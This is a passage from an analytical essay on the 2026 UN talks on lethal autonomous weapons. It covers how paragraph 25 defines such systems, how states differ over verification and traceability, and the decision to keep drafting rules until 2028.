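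According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair presented the finished report to the preparatory committee in September. He covered the characterisation of LAWS, the law that applies to them, human control, risk reduction and accountability, but did not mention link loss or international inspection. Human Rights Watch's account mentions neither. Summaries like these could omit a passing reference to link loss, but they would be unlikely to omit an inspection system, because Russia had objected to a clause about states investigating themselves.

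In the English transcript, France's delegate credited the report with "verification measures", but listed them between prohibitions and risk reduction, where the chair had put human control. The French word *contrôle* can mean either checking or control, so an interpreter may have mistranslated a reference to human control.

### Does a dormant mode count?

Paragraph 25 of the report characterises a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other components that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, in a way that causes death. On 4 September, shortly before adoption, the chair recorded the group's understanding that the whole description refers to what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered wording based on a weapon's intended purpose or primary function but had not adopted it.

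On that reading, an armed drone with a hunting mode is a LAWS even if its owner has switched the mode off and set the drone to return home. The Pentagon's current rule is open to argument here because it depends on what the owner intends. The capability wording makes intent irrelevant, but it does not settle how close a drone must be to being able to hunt before it counts as a LAWS.

| What the owner must do before the drone can hunt | Is it a LAWS already? |
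|---|---|
| Change one parameter | Yes |
| Enter an unlocking code held by the manufacturer | Probably, since the software is on board |
| Load a new program | Unclear |
| Fit a processor | Probably not |

The third row matters most. If a drone counts as a LAWS because its owner could load a hunting program in five minutes, so does almost every armed drone with a camera and a good processor. If it doesn't count, a state could keep the program on a server and load it on the first day of a war. Negotiators could build reversal time into the definition by setting a time limit, for example by including any drone that its owner can convert within 24 hours.

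Classifying the drone as a LAWS would subject it to the measures for LAWS without making it illegal, and a drone that always flies home would meet most of those measures easily. A rival would learn nothing from the classification unless states also declared which of their weapons were LAWS, and the December draft did not call for such declarations.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis by Aurel Sari, finds a different problem in the word "combination". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that a weapon could work without, such as a weather station supplying data to a missile battery. The final text requires only that they operate together. The chair thought the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts it. In a military network, one sensor may find a target, a computer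 elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is nearest may attack, so Sari concludes that it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

In such a network, losing the link can have the opposite effect from the cases considered so far. A drone that relies on a distant computer to recognise tanks can no longer do so when a jammer cuts the connection, so the drone alone may not be a LAWS. An inspector who examined only the drone could easily misclassify the whole system.

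Paragraph 25 also covers targets that people have chosen. Setting the characteristics of possible targets does not take a weapon out of the category, because the weapon still selects the objects that fit them. Choosing a "specific group of targets" does, but the chair explained that the personnel who plan, decide on or carry out the attack must have determined the group themselves, and gave a particular formation as an example. The Pentagon's glossary uses much the same example. However, "personnel" is wider than "operator" and could include a staff officer who picked the formation from a satellite picture hours before launch.

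This exception fits awkwardly with the emphasis on capability. A drone might lose its link on the way to attack six tanks an officer has selected, and also have a dormant mode for hunting other tanks. Its owner would deny that it was a LAWS because the officer chose the targets, while an accuser would cite the dormant mode. The chair said that the provisions belong together and must be read consistently, but that does not settle the dispute. If capability always decides whether a weapon is a LAWS, the exception covers only weapons that can attack only targets a person has selected.

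The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) supported a wide scope, and in August it asked delegates not to narrow the characterisation then under discussion, which it called "workable and principled". It had long wanted to drop the word "lethal". Article 36 (2024), a group that campaigns on weapons law, also objected to the word, arguing that lethality is an effect of a weapon and not one of its characteristics. The final wording instead made loss of life part of the description, although the chair added that any system with the capability is included when somebody uses it. Turkey accepted the paragraph only as a description that later talks could revise.

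### Who objects to what

A government's position on a treaty does not determine its position on verification. The 1996 mine protocol is legally binding but has no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union never ratified SALT II, yet they monitored each other's compliance by satellite. In the Geneva talks, positions on the two were often hard to tell apart, because most delegations argued about whether an agreement should be legally binding and few mentioned verification.

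| Delegation | New binding rules | Checks and transparency |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed | Voluntary exchanges of practice |
| Russia | Opposed | Objected to a duty to investigate its own incidents |
| Turkey | Opposed | No sharing of source code or training data |
| India | Wanted more deliberation | Discussion of how states apply the elements at home |
| China | Wanted rules to develop by consensus | Silent |
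| Pakistan | Supported negotiations | Traceability and internal investigations |
| Austria, South Africa | Supported negotiations | Silent |

"Silent" here refers to what these governments told the preparatory committee in September. In a few sentences, China welcomed the report and hoped for a mandate everyone could accept. This does not show whether China would allow inspections.

Turkey came closest to rejecting a method of verification outright. Its delegate said that nobody should read the report as "requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". That would rule out Mittelsteadt's open zones, in which inspectors read the code that controls the use of force, but not cutting a drone's link in front of witnesses or keeping a sealed video of the operator's screen. Turkey also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

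The United States and Russia both oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. They differ more on openness. The American delegate suggested that states exchange information on how they apply the laws of war to LAWS, and called this "a confidence building and transparency measure". A rival could learn useful things this way, such as whether a country tests its drones under jamming, but it could not check the answers. Russia told the same meeting that states themselves should decide the forms and methods of human control. This position and its objection to internal investigations leave very little for anyone else to check.

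India's proposal resembles the American one. India wanted a forum where governments could discuss how they were applying the agreed elements, and it opposed anything that would impede legitimate research. Governments would be as free to choose what they report in such a forum as they are under the mine protocol.

Pakistan's position shows most clearly that a state can support a treaty without supporting inspection. Pakistan joined Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), in which 39 parties and three observer states said they were ready to negotiate. A year later it pushed harder than most for traceability, so that weapons would leave evidence. But it was content for the weapons' owners to examine that evidence, and it reassured Russia that the duty to investigate prescribed no outside forum, procedure or institution.

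Other supporters of a treaty said even less about how to check compliance. Switzerland favoured a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. South Africa wanted a clear negotiating mandate, and Austria warned that another round of discussion would settle nothing. None of the three mentioned inspection. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, listed no side events on verification for the 2026 sessions, although one event on procurement touched on legal reviews and quality assurance.

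They may have been silent for tactical reasons. A government that has spent ten years trying to start negotiations has little to gain from raising a technical problem that opponents could use to delay the talks. Many diplomats may also see lethal autonomous weapons as a matter for the laws of war, which rarely provide for inspections, rather than for arms control.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked for more evidence than most governments did. On 2 September it urged delegates to keep predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and argued that users must understand a weapon well enough to control it. Meeting these demands would let users check their own weapons, but it would help a foreign investigator only if the owner shared the records.

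### Two more years

Support for negotiations grew quickly before the CCW's Review Conference in November. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 CCW parties. By early September, Human Rights Watch put the total at 76, including 70 parties. Those 70 make up 55 per cent of the CCW's membership, but a majority is not enough because the CCW decides by consensus.

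Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a state can want a binding instrument without agreeing to negotiate one from this text. On 18 November, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned governments to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

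The parties did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that they could not agree on a specific mandate for a legally binding ban. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), they decided on 20 November that the group of experts would keep drafting rules until 2028. The group is also to recommend whether those rules should be legally binding.

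This gives supporters of a treaty a drafting process in 2027 and 2028. If the group makes its recommendation by consensus, as it adopted its report, an opponent such as Russia, Turkey or the United States could block a treaty recommendation on its own. A non-binding text could still contain useful checks. For instance, governments could promise to hold joint link-loss tests, and a rival would learn as much from watching one as it would under a treaty. But the rival would have no legal right to complain if governments stopped inviting it.

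The United States had suggested in September that any new mandate include more annual sessions and subgroups on specific legal or technical issues. It did not propose a subgroup on verification, but a technical subgroup would be a natural place to ask how an autopilot behaves when its link fails, before diplomats settle the wording.

### Should the rules come first?

The argument for agreeing on rules before working out how to verify them is based on the laws of war. States forbid attacks on civilians without inspecting each other's target lists beforehand, and the rule still affects what armies train people to do, what lawyers approve and what courts can punish. A ban on hunting for targets after link loss could work the same way. An engineer ordered to program the forbidden setting would know it was forbidden and might refuse or report the order. Pakistan says the 1996 mine rules stopped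 one of its weapons programmes without any inspectors.

There is also a practical reason to agree on rules before solving verification. Engineers cannot design a test for a rule that does not exist. For example, they would need to know whether a drone may finish an attack on a selected truck to determine whether inspectors must examine the drone's tracker. If governments had to solve verification first, opponents could also delay a treaty by raising one technical doubt after another, as in the nuclear test-ban debate.

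The comparison with civilians has a weakness, though. An army usually gains little from attacking civilians, but a limit on fallback settings costs it attacks whenever the enemy jams its drones. A government deciding whether to accept the limit has to ask how likely its rival is to keep it. Let *c* be what the limit costs the government, *b* what it gains if its rival keeps the limit too, and *p* the chance that the rival does. Joining is worthwhile if

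*p* × *b* > *c*

In the earlier invented example, a government that accepted a limit like the 2012 clause lost 20 attacks out of 100 when the enemy jammed late and 60 when it jammed early. Suppose the rival's restraint is worth 40 attacks to the government. With late jamming, the government should join if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to comply, and good verification could raise its confidence above that level. With early jamming, the government would lose 60 attacks to gain at most 40, so even perfect verification would not make the limit worthwhile on military grounds alone.

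Another reason for caution is that verification may never come if diplomats leave it for later. The CCW's own mine protocol still has no inspectors after 30 years. The strong nuclear inspection systems that Baker studied did follow weaker ones, but even the weaker ones included some checking.

A text without inspectors could still be testable. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" gives an investigator almost nothing to check. A better rule would allow a weapon that has lost contact to attack only an object that a person selected beforehand, and would require its owner to keep a record of the selection and of the last valid signal for two years. A government accused of breaking the rule could release the record without letting foreigners into its bases. The removal of traceability was therefore a greater loss than the absence of inspectors, whom hardly anyone had proposed. Restoring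 it by 2028 would require Russia's consent, and in September Russia wanted to delete even a duty to investigate its own incidents.
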